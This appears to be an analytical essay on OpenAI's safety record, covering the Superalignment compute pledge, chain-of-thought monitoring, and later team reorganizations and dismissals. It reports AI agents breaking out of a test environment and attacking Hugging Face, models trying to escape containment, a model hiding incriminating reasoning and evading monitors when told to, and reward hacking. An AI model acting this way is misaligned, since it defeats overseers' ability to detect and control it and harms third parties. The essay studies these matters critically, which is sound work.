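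The comparison is rough because the two percentages have different bases. OpenAI pledged a share of its July 2023 compute, whereas Farrow and Marantz's sources described a share of the company's compute, presumably when they worked there. If OpenAI averaged twice as many chips during those months as in July 2023, 1–2% of the larger supply would be 1.7–3.5 units, and the shortfall on the 5% reading would be much smaller. However, if the sources were counting chips, and the team's old chips did half as much work as the average chip, the team's real share of computing power was only 0.5–1%.

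Growth in OpenAI's compute would have reduced the share needed to meet the smaller versions of the pledge. If its compute doubled every year, its chips could do 100, 200, 400 and 800 units of work in the four years, or 1,500 in total. A pledge of 20 units would be 1.3% of that. OpenAI could have delivered the promised total by giving the team, for all four years, the same small share it reportedly gave it for ten months.

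Providing most of the compute later would have suited the research, since the team would have needed most of it only once it had an automated researcher to run. The team would also have struggled to spend so much money at the start. If the compute was worth a billion dollars, spreading it evenly over four years would mean $250 million a year, or about $10 million for each of 25 people. A research chief might reasonably have wanted to see results before releasing that much.

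OpenAI's executives don't seem to have made this defence themselves. An executive who planned to provide most of the compute later would have told Leike so. If Farrow and Marantz's account is right, Murati told him that the promise had never been realistic, which makes sense only if she was thinking of one of the larger readings or if the company had never planned for any of them. The refusals also show that the team had experiments it wanted to run and couldn't, so it wasn't limited by its capacity to use compute.

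The pledge was also ambiguous about who was supposed to receive the compute. OpenAI had dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its "chief basic research bet" for that purpose, and said it expected many other teams to contribute. The company could therefore have counted some work outside the team and, in principle, gone on honouring the pledge after May 2024. But it would have needed to identify that work and measure the compute it used. When Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly defended the company's safety strategy that month, they didn't mention the 20%.

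### From the board crisis to Leike's resignation

After the board fired Altman in November 2023, the staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, said he deeply regretted his part. He left the board and never came back to work, although he formally remained an employee until May 2024. According to some reports, he led the Superalignment team remotely in those months, but Kahn's sources said he no longer had access to its work.

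Leike had to argue for chips without him, and he was falling out with Altman over other things too. In February 2024 the press reported that Altman wanted to raise trillions of dollars for a chip venture. Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in", and Leike wrote to him, urging him not to falsely suggest that they had approved the effort.

The team lost several researchers that winter and spring. William Saunders resigned in February, and in April OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information. Still, about 25 people were left when the company disbanded the team. Leike had put the number at about 20 in an interview some six months earlier. These counts are loose, but they make it unlikely that the research ended for lack of researchers. The team stayed roughly the same size or grew slightly while OpenAI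 refused it the chips the team said it needed.

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI released its new model GPT-4o. Leike followed within hours with a two-word post, "I resigned", as Fortune reported. Three days later, he explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the previous few months and had sometimes struggled for compute.

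Leike's list of what OpenAI was underfunding is more useful evidence than his line about "shiny products", which most outlets quoted. He wanted more effort on security, monitoring, preparedness (testing for catastrophic risks), robustness against attack and effects on society, as well as on superalignment. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having moved resources from long-term alignment to near-term safeguards, because he complained that the safeguards were short of resources too. He could have been wrong about other people's budgets, but as an executive he was in a better position to know than most.

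It's unclear whether Leike's resignation caused the end of the team or was a response to it. By Kahn's account, the reassignments came after both leaders had left. But OpenAI said it had begun integrating the team's work into its other research "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If that is true, OpenAI had begun to break up the team while Leike was still running it, so the closure wasn't merely a response to his departure. The company had an interest in presenting the merger as planned, though. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on leave at OpenAI and a member of the team, wrote that Leike's departure shocked him.

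### OpenAI's defence

Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on 18 May. They argued that nobody could imagine every future scenario, so the company needed a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. OpenAI had improved GPT-4's behaviour and its monitoring for abuse by learning from how people used the model. The year before, it had adopted a Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for assessing catastrophic risks. Altman and Brockman expected future systems to act on people's behalf, and said this would require an enormous amount of foundational work. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) noted that they were willing to delay releases if the systems weren't safe enough.

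This view of safety research is defensible, because methods designed for hypothetical systems may fail on the ones companies build, and tests on real models can at least expose mistakes. OpenAI had also adopted the Preparedness Framework months before Leike left, which is some evidence that Altman and Brockman's interest in testing predated the criticism.

Aaronson had come to a similar view for his own reasons. In the comments to his post *Openness on OpenAI*, he wrote that the board crisis had convinced him that only dramatic empirical evidence, and not safety researchers' bad feelings, would get anyone to slow AI down. He therefore thought research on dangerous capabilities had become more important relative to other safety work. Aaronson held no equity in OpenAI and, as far as he knew, no agreement stopped him from criticizing it, so he had less reason than most insiders to adopt a convenient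 opinion. He also said the people he had met there were serious about the mission, though he admitted he had mostly met those who worked on safety.

His example shows that a sincere, well-informed person could have wanted to shift effort towards evaluations in 2024. But he was comparing kinds of safety research, and he didn't say that OpenAI should have refused his team's requests for chips. A lesson drawn from the events of November also could not have justified refusals before then.

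Altman and Brockman's argument has a similar gap, because a preference for empirical work is no reason to close the Superalignment team, which was already experimenting on existing models. OpenAI had said in its original announcement that current models could be used to study many of the team's research problems empirically, and the weak-to-strong paper reported such experiments. Altman and Brockman also did not say that the team's approach had failed. They named scalable oversight, one of its main topics, among the hard problems that still needed solutions, and promised to continue safety research "targeting different timescales".

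When Leike left, Timothy Lee, a journalist who wasn't worried about extinction from AI, had asked more pointed questions. He wanted to know whether Altman thought the team had taken the wrong approach or its leaders had managed it badly, and whether its resources would go to a new effort. An answer to any of these would have helped to show that OpenAI was reallocating resources for a good reason, but the reply contains none. A company also benefits from concluding that the best safety research is testing the models it is about to sell, since it would have to do much of that testing anyway. That fits motivated updating, although Altman and Brockman may have been right.

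The better argument for closing the team is that safety researchers should work among other researchers. Aaron Holmes reported in The Information that several AI safety experts thought separating the team from the rest of research might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it created an us-versus-them dynamic. Google and Meta had also spread safety staff across their organizations, and gave similar reasons. Critics replied that only a dedicated team can make sure safety work gets resources and a say in decisions.

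OpenAI's experience complicates the critics' case. The Superalignment team was separate, was led by a famous scientist and had been publicly promised computing power, yet by most accounts it got very little. Independence is evidently not enough to secure a team's budget. But this does little to defend OpenAI, because moving researchers to another part of the company doesn't justify withholding chips from them beforehand. Holmes also noted that the new structure appeared to give Altman more power. The Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI created later that month consisted of Altman and three other members of its eight-person board.

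### When the shortage began

Five sources told Kahn that the shortage worsened after the board crisis, while a sixth said it was there from the start. Both accounts may be true, since OpenAI could have given the team too little computing power all along and refused its requests even more often after November. Leike's phrase "over the past few months" fits the majority's account, but he was describing when the work became harder and harder, so the shortage could have begun earlier.

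If the shortage began at once, neither new results nor the loss of Sutskever can explain it. The team had barely started, OpenAI had just told the public that many ideas had shown promise in preliminary experiments, and Sutskever was at the height of his influence. Neglect then becomes the most likely explanation, and the report that Murati thought the promised share of computing power had never been realistic supports it. The main innocent alternative is that OpenAI was waiting for the team to hire people and develop its experiments. That might account for a small first budget, but it doesn't explain well why OpenAI routinely refused specific requests.

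If the team had adequate support until November and lost it afterwards, the obvious cause is Sutskever's loss of influence, since reportedly nobody else on the team had the standing to win arguments over chips. The effect would have been quick under the allocation system, because executives could turn down flex requests the day after he stopped coming in and reduce the regular budget at the next quarterly review.

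The executives who controlled the chips may also have trusted the team less, or wanted to help it less, after its leader tried to remove the chief executive in November. Mowshowitz thinks a culture clash or political fight fits the facts much better than a lack of money, given how easily OpenAI could raise capital. Hostility toward the team and the loss of its sponsor predict the same timing, so the dates don't show which explanation is right. Neither is neglect in the strict sense unless commercial priorities also played a part.

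Even on this version of events, research results are unlikely to have prompted the reallocation. The team's best-known result from those months, the weak-to-strong paper, was mixed but fairly encouraging, and OpenAI offered outside researchers grants to build on it. It would be strange for OpenAI to publish the finding and pay others to pursue it, yet conclude that the work wasn't worth its own chips. The team might have had worse unpublished results, but then Altman and Brockman would have had good reason to mention them in May.

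OpenAI's records could settle much of this. If OpenAI budgeted by calendar quarter, four budgets covered the team's whole existence, and OpenAI would have set two of them before the board crisis. A small share of computing power in those first two would support the dissenting source and point to neglect. A sharp fall in the share between the end of 2023 and the start of 2024 would point to Sutskever's departure, or resentment over what he had done, as the cause.

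For now, the refusals look much more like neglect than justified reallocation. OpenAI never tried the research at the promised scale, and no published result gave it a reason to stop. Nothing indicates that the withheld chips went to other safety work. The loss of Sutskever probably made things worse, and may explain most of the refusals if the sixth source is wrong.

The decision to close the team is easier to defend. The team had only 1–2% of the company's compute, so closing it freed little for others, and a need for compute is a weak explanation for the decision. By then the team had lost both leaders, and spreading its members across the company could have been a sensible way to keep them working on the same problems. Sutskever, at least, had not changed his mind about the research. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports his 2026 testimony that the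 team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term". Whether the merger was good for safety depends on what those 25 people did next, and on whether the testing that Altman and Brockman had praised received the support that Leike's team had not. In 2026 the company also broke up its preparedness team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

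## OpenAI's reliance on reading its models' reasoning

By September 2026 OpenAI's main check on whether its models were aligned was *chain-of-thought monitoring*, which its 2023 plan hadn't mentioned. In this method a monitor, usually another AI model, looks for bad intentions or behaviour in the reasoning a model writes out. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki, who became chief scientist when Sutskever left, called it the company's "primary bet" for checking alignment.

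Pachocki's case for the bet starts with generalization. Developers train a model in some situations and need it to keep the same values in others, and he thinks both common ways of training for this are fragile. In the first, a grader (usually an AI) rewards actions that fit a written set of principles. This works well on average but depends on how many situations the training covers. In summer 2026, for example, OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits. The second draws on examples of good conduct in the text the model first learned from. But if a developer then trains the model hard on difficult goals, it may learn to bend good-sounding reasoning to reach them.

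No satisfactory theory predicts when either method will fail, and Pachocki doubts that anyone will find one soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore thinks that being able to test alignment methods empirically is "arguably even more important" than the methods themselves.

Monitoring offers such a test if the developer bases a model's reward only on its results, not its reasoning. A model penalized for writing down a plan to cheat can avoid the penalty by giving up the plan or by no longer writing it down. Without that penalty, it has no direct incentive to hide the plan. Pachocki acknowledges that a bad tendency may never show up in the reasoning if the model can act on it without reasoning. A model might tell a one-line lie without writing any reasoning, but it would probably need to write some to carry out a long theft of data. Pachocki therefore claims only that monitors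 can watch how models use the extra ability they gain by reasoning.

Early evidence supported this approach. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the project's research paper, found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

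### A replacement for part of the 2023 plan

Chain-of-thought monitoring helps only with the checking stage of the Superalignment plan, not with training models on tasks that people can't judge. It might reveal a fault that a model has detected in its own million-line program, but if the model hasn't detected the fault, its reasoning contains little evidence of it.

Pachocki's essay mentions neither debate nor weak-to-strong generalization. Some of the old agenda survives in practice, since using AI to grade AI is a form of scalable oversight. According to its job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, OpenAI also has a team that studies whether written reasoning is monitorable enough to support scalable oversight.

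There is a good case that OpenAI was justified in shifting effort to the new method. It released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so its 2023 plan could hardly have relied on monitoring such models. The method also had support outside the company. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Pachocki co-wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Redwood Research, among others, called it a unique opportunity for safety and recommended more research. But the paper also warned that the method would miss some misbehaviour, and recommending research on a method is a weaker endorsement than making it a company's main check.

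The new opportunity to monitor models' reasoning doesn't excuse OpenAI's earlier refusals to give the Superalignment team computing power, because nobody has said that OpenAI was saving the chips for monitoring research. The opportunity was also convenient for OpenAI, since the reasoning models that made monitoring possible were its next big product. Pachocki writes that progress on alignment has generally been "very intertwined" with general AI progress. That may be true, but a company selling AI would also like to believe it, so motivated updating remains possible.

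### Hidden reasoning and the rule against training on it

OpenAI hid o1-preview's raw reasoning from users. Pachocki says the main purpose was to protect the reasoning from training pressure in the long term. He doesn't explain how that pressure would arise, but users who saw strange or offensive reasoning would presumably complain, and OpenAI would be tempted to train the model to write something more presentable. The model might then learn to make its reasoning look better without changing its behaviour.

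In a footnote, Pachocki gives a secondary reason for hiding the reasoning, which is to prevent *distillation*, where a competitor trains its own model on another model's output. Written reasoning is especially useful for this because it contains the steps as well as the answer. A company that cared only about competitors would also have hidden the reasoning, so the decision to hide it barely helps distinguish a safety motive from a commercial one. Pachocki says that monitoring was explicitly the bigger priority throughout, but he was writing two years later as the executive responsible. Internal documents from 2024 that weighed the two reasons would be better evidence.

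OpenAI's rule against training on the reasoning is more informative, because it does nothing to stop copying and denies the company a way to shape its models' behaviour. OpenAI disclosed that it had broken this rule by accidentally grading some models' reasoning during training. It investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says the evidence removed 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Disclosing the mistake was embarrassing, and a company that had hidden the reasoning only to protect its product would have had little reason to investigate it.

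### Evidence that monitoring is weakening

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, and called this good news for monitoring. Six months later, Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on such monitoring was "progressively diminishing".

He gave three causes. Models now talk to people and other AI systems and use tools while they reason, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to separate out the reasoning it wants to leave unsupervised. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, better *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, has made models much smarter even when they don't write out any reasoning.

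OpenAI can't easily avoid the effect of better pretraining on monitorability, because that effect comes with the general progress the company is seeking. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, with Pachocki among the senior authors, examined two stand-ins for monitorability: how capable a model is without written reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. The researchers found that models with lower *perplexity*, which predict text better, could do more without writing out their reasoning. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers called both measures imperfect but concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they scale. This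 conclusion is more credible from OpenAI's researchers than from a competitor's, because OpenAI relies on monitoring.

Pachocki's list omits architecture, which a company controls more directly than the other causes. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by the LessWrong contributor draganover (2026), cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a network runs information through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. If the report is right, OpenAI may have weakened its main check through a design decision.

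The trend also appears in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports on these tests and finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, three days before Pachocki's essay. The model's safety report (system card) described a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) added that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra sometimes avoided detection when testers told it to. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) noted that the 2025 paper Pachocki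 co-wrote had asked developers to report such changes, and in this case OpenAI did.

OpenAI defended the release by saying that most of the worrying results came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But a monitor also raises fewer flags when it misses more violations. If, for example, each model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's violations but only 40 of Astra's, the number of flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour. OpenAI also found that Astra respected security boundaries better in other tests, so the improvement may well be real, but the drop in flags is weaker evidence for it than it first appears.

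The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training restored much of the lost monitorability in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. The same method made ordinary models easier to monitor on three benchmarks. This supports Pachocki's hope that the problem is not insurmountable. However, training a model to be easier to monitor is hard to reconcile with a policy of leaving its reasoning alone, since the model might learn to write whatever satisfies the monitor. The researchers recognized a version of this risk and said such training should avoid making models better at choosing when to make their reasoning legible.

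### How OpenAI has responded

If OpenAI chose chain-of-thought monitoring because the evidence favoured it, evidence that the method is failing should lead the company to move resources into other checks, or to scale more slowly until it has them. If OpenAI did neither, convenience would become the likelier explanation for its original choice.

As further checks, Pachocki wants to better understand how different training objectives affect the models' reasoning, and to combine reading it with monitors that have direct access to the network's internal activity. He said OpenAI was actively pursuing these ideas, but gave no figures for staff or computing power.

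OpenAI uses at least one monitoring method that does not depend on reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. By late October, these detectors were the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The investigators still read whatever reasoning is available, so the detectors supplement chain-of-thought monitoring more than they replace it.

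OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it). This figure differs from the 2023 pledge in two ways. It is a share of the monitored compute rather than of the company's total, so if the monitored work used 30 of every 100 units of the company's compute, monitoring it would take about 6 more. The extra compute also runs a safeguard on current models, whereas the pledge was for solving the alignment of superintelligence. Still, a company that had lost interest in checking its models would not spend this much compute on monitoring them.

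The evidence of slower scaling is harder to interpret. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack, early signs of Astra's hacking ability and rapid progress in its internal research. It did not mention declining monitorability, and it would probably have paused after the attack even if its models' reasoning had been perfectly readable. Altman said OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

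In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company was resuming frontier training. The new defences were mainly for containment, such as offline environments that the company's strongest models had tried to break out of. These defences limit the damage a misaligned model can do, but they don't make its intentions easier to read.

Meanwhile, pretraining kept improving. In November, OpenAI published the perplexity of its successive models as a step towards shared limits on scaling, even though this helped competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that the figures had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but had improved greatly by GPT-6.2, and improved again in the next internal model. By OpenAI's own findings, that model should be able to do still more without writing its reasoning down.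 This is the best evidence against the company on this test, because OpenAI is continuing the kind of scaling it expects to weaken its primary bet.

Pachocki seems to accept that this can't continue. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". A chief scientist has little commercial reason to volunteer this, so he probably means it. But he set no date or threshold, so a lab could slow down slightly and claim to have followed his advice.

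In his essay, Pachocki also writes that the best argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this circular and thought it was hard to reconcile with Pachocki's call for a slowdown. The need for defence will grow as AI improves, so it could justify postponing a slowdown indefinitely. Pachocki warns against using this argument to excuse recklessness, but doesn't explain how a lab should tell when it is doing so.

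OpenAI has since proposed rules that might force the decision. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI describes monitorability as central to its own safety cases. According to the AI-assisted news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company later suggested making monitorability the first safety check shared by all labs, but left open the threshold and how a lab would pass. Until OpenAI sets that threshold, the clearest sign that it is acting on the evidence would be if it delayed or redesigned a model specifically because it could no longer monitor the model's reasoning.

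## OpenAI's safety and evaluation teams after 2024

When Altman and Brockman defended OpenAI's safety strategy in May 2024, they focused on testing and monitoring. If the company had moved resources from long-term alignment to this work, the teams doing it should have grown or gained authority over the next two years. Outsiders can't see each team's budget, so they must judge from OpenAI's reorganizations, its hiring and what former employees have said. Some widely reported team closures have little bearing on the question, because those teams neither tested models nor did alignment research.

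### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The Obsolete Newsletter reported that OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes the team's job as helping both OpenAI and society prepare for AGI. Brundage thought he could be more effective outside the company. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him on AI governance, later gave the end of the team as one of her reasons for leaving, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. Losing the team may matter a great deal, but because it worked on policy, its loss neither supports nor undermines the claim that testing replaced alignment research.

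Altman had announced the Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, a month before Brundage left. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist". According to Çıtak's *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson put the number at six or seven, said they would do similar work in their new roles and described the change as routine restructuring. Achiam left OpenAI in July 2026.

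Some press reports made the disbanding of the Mission Alignment team look like a second Superalignment closure. Ropek wrote that the team had worked on making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" (*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, 2026). That wording matches OpenAI's job advertisement for a different group, the Alignment team. Çıtak also describes Mission Alignment partly in terms of the Alignment team's remit.

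OpenAI described Achiam's own work differently, saying in a speaker biography for its *Event Replay* (2025) that he helped with "defining and evangelizing the mission". Weights & Biases' *More leadership changes at OpenAI* reported that Altman created the post to keep OpenAI's culture and operations in line with that mission. Superalignment aimed instead to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, so Mission Alignment was not its successor, and closing it ended no technical programme. The closure did remove a small group whose job was to remind the rest of the company of its mission.

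### The July 2026 merger and the Preparedness team

The next reorganization did affect the people who test models. Johannes Heidecke had run OpenAI's safety systems since 2024. He was responsible for model alignment, reward systems that score a model's behaviour against written rules, and preparedness evaluations, which look for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, Wired reported that he was leaving and that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under one leader. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new position of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent head.

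It's unclear whether this gave safety staff more authority or less. Glaese could bring their concerns directly into research decisions. But she would also have to settle conflicts between safety and research that two executives might otherwise have argued out, and an executive who settles a conflict alone doesn't have to explain the decision to anyone.

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took charge of it in July 2024 and stepped down within a year to become, in his words, "an intern" elsewhere in the company, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, responsibility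 had passed to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public.

"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web the next day. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI's ability to improve itself, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

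Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate risks, and they differ mainly over whether those leaders still form a team. If all of them report to Jain, she can compare one risk with another, which partly answers The Next Web's complaint that no single team still had the whole picture. But people can share a manager without sharing a budget or a standard of evidence, and the spokesperson mentioned neither. Splitting the work by subject could also have been an improvement, because biologists and hackers need different skills to test a model, and each group might do better under its own specialist.

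But neither version shows that the team grew. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had good reason to publicize any expansion of its testing staff, and a spokesperson rebutting a story about the team's closure would naturally have mentioned one. The spokesperson did not, which is modest evidence against the claim that OpenAI had been directing resources to Preparedness.

### David Robinson's criticism

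In early October 2026, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany its major launches. According to the Chinese technology site ifanr (2026), he oversaw these reports for 12 frontier releases and also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. He therefore worked in the part of the company that should have gained from a shift towards testing.

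Robinson explained his resignation in an Atlantic essay, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He repeated his criticism of the company's culture on NPR, in Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). He objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and improving its guardrails in response. He argued that this trial and error guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy and slow planning that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster. He wrote that he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe.

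Altman and Brockman had praised the same practice in 2024 as a "tight feedback loop". A defender could say that airlines and nuclear operators learned much of what they know from accidents, and that nobody yet has the experience with AI that careful planning would draw on. That is a fair argument about small failures, but it is much weaker for systems whose first serious failure might be irreversible, the kind OpenAI says it expects to build.

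Robinson said that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes. This is ambiguous evidence about whether the team had enough resources, since even a growing team can be overworked if the company releases models quickly enough. His account is clearer evidence about authority, because he led the writing of OpenAI's safety rules and still did not think he could change how the company worked from inside. He concluded that much of the pressure for safety would have to come from outside.

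OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. He also said it was improving security, training, outside evaluation and real-time monitoring. The two-week training pause in August supports part of his reply. But he did not address Robinson's complaints about the pace of work or the lack of staff from other high-risk industries. Outsiders could partly check the complaint about staff by looking at the careers of the people OpenAI hires for safety.

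Robinson acknowledged that he had hired a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak was his alone.

### The October dismissals

By the time Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on things the company had recently said were central to its safety plans. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, describes their jobs. Korbak had been investigating why monitorability had fallen in models like Astra, and was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang co-led the programme on safety cases. Balesni worked on alignment evaluations and on getting companies to commit jointly to keeping their models monitorable.

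OpenAI said it had "parted ways" with three safety researchers after an investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not describe the violations, but said that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. Korbak said that OpenAI had told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that the company had fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

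The letter gives a separate explanation for each of them. Korbak said he had tried to follow OpenAI's policies during an unprecedented investigation, when the company was still writing some of those policies. Balesni said that board members and senior executives knew about his work with other companies, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked IT to remove the access once she no longer needed it, but IT did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking the story in The Information about less monitorable model designs.

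Their accounts are much more specific than OpenAI's, which makes them easier to check and so somewhat more credible. Yet Wang's case fits Balesni's theory poorly, because opening the wrong email has no obvious connection to putting safety ahead of profit. OpenAI's stated reason, the handling of sensitive information, at least covers all three cases. But companies don't usually dismiss people for an accident they reported at once, so OpenAI either knows something that isn't in the letter or was being unusually strict. According to ifanr, Achiam, who had by then left the company, didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose technical secrets, but thought it mattered a great deal what they had supposedly mishandled.

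Settling the dispute would require documents that OpenAI has not made public. The policies in force that summer would show whether the rules were as clear as the company says. Messages from Korbak's and Balesni's managers would show who had approved the pair's outside contacts. It would also help to know whether OpenAI has treated similar lapses by product staff the same way.

Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, it lost people who were working on its main method of checking alignment, less than a month after its chief scientist wrote that the method was weakening. The researchers also said that former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They aren't neutral judges of that. But 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on "pacing" AI development, a term the letter credits to Wang, so many employees may have wondered what they were still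 allowed to do.

### The alignment teams still hiring

OpenAI has continued to recruit for technical alignment work, some of it close to the Superalignment agenda. One job it advertised is *Researcher, Alignment*, in a posting that reporters mistook for a description of Mission Alignment. The role includes designing scalable oversight methods and new ways of using AI in alignment research, both of which were part of the 2023 plan. It also includes experiments on how alignment changes with computing power, data and the length of a model's tasks.

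According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, the Alignment Oversight team studies how people can supervise, constrain and correct increasingly intelligent systems. It also builds tools already in use, including one that monitors the actions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The team wants to use what these tools catch to train better-behaved models without making the tools less reliable, which is also a risk when training on a model's written reasoning.

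The Alignment Science team works on training models to follow users' intentions and report honestly on what they did. Its published research includes "confessions", which OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes as training a model to admit shortcomings after it has answered. For example, a model might admit that it ignored an instruction or found a way to score well without doing the task. If confessions remained honest in very capable models, they would help with the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve, since people wouldn't have to find flaws the model had already pointed out. But a model would still have to notice its own mistakes, and one that wanted to deceive its developers would have a reason to lie in its confession too.

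It is hard to argue that OpenAI gave up long-term alignment for testing, because the same people on these teams often do both. But they seem to plan less far ahead than before. Superalignment had four years to solve the core problems, while the Alignment Oversight team typically plans research projects of three to six months, alongside shorter bursts of work on deployed systems. Short projects can add up to a long programme if someone makes sure that each builds on the last, but they can also become a series of repairs to whatever model is about to launch.

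OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Misalignment Research* describes another team in the safety systems division, which the company was building to identify and measure the risks of misaligned AGI "far in advance of when they can pose harm". One of the team's tasks was to create realistic demonstrations of how AI systems could go wrong. The advertisement does not show how large the team became or what happened to it after Heidecke left.

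Job advertisements are weak evidence that a team is growing, because a company may be hiring to replace people who quit. The advertisements are good evidence of what OpenAI wants its teams to work on, and published research, such as the confessions work, shows that OpenAI does at least some of it.

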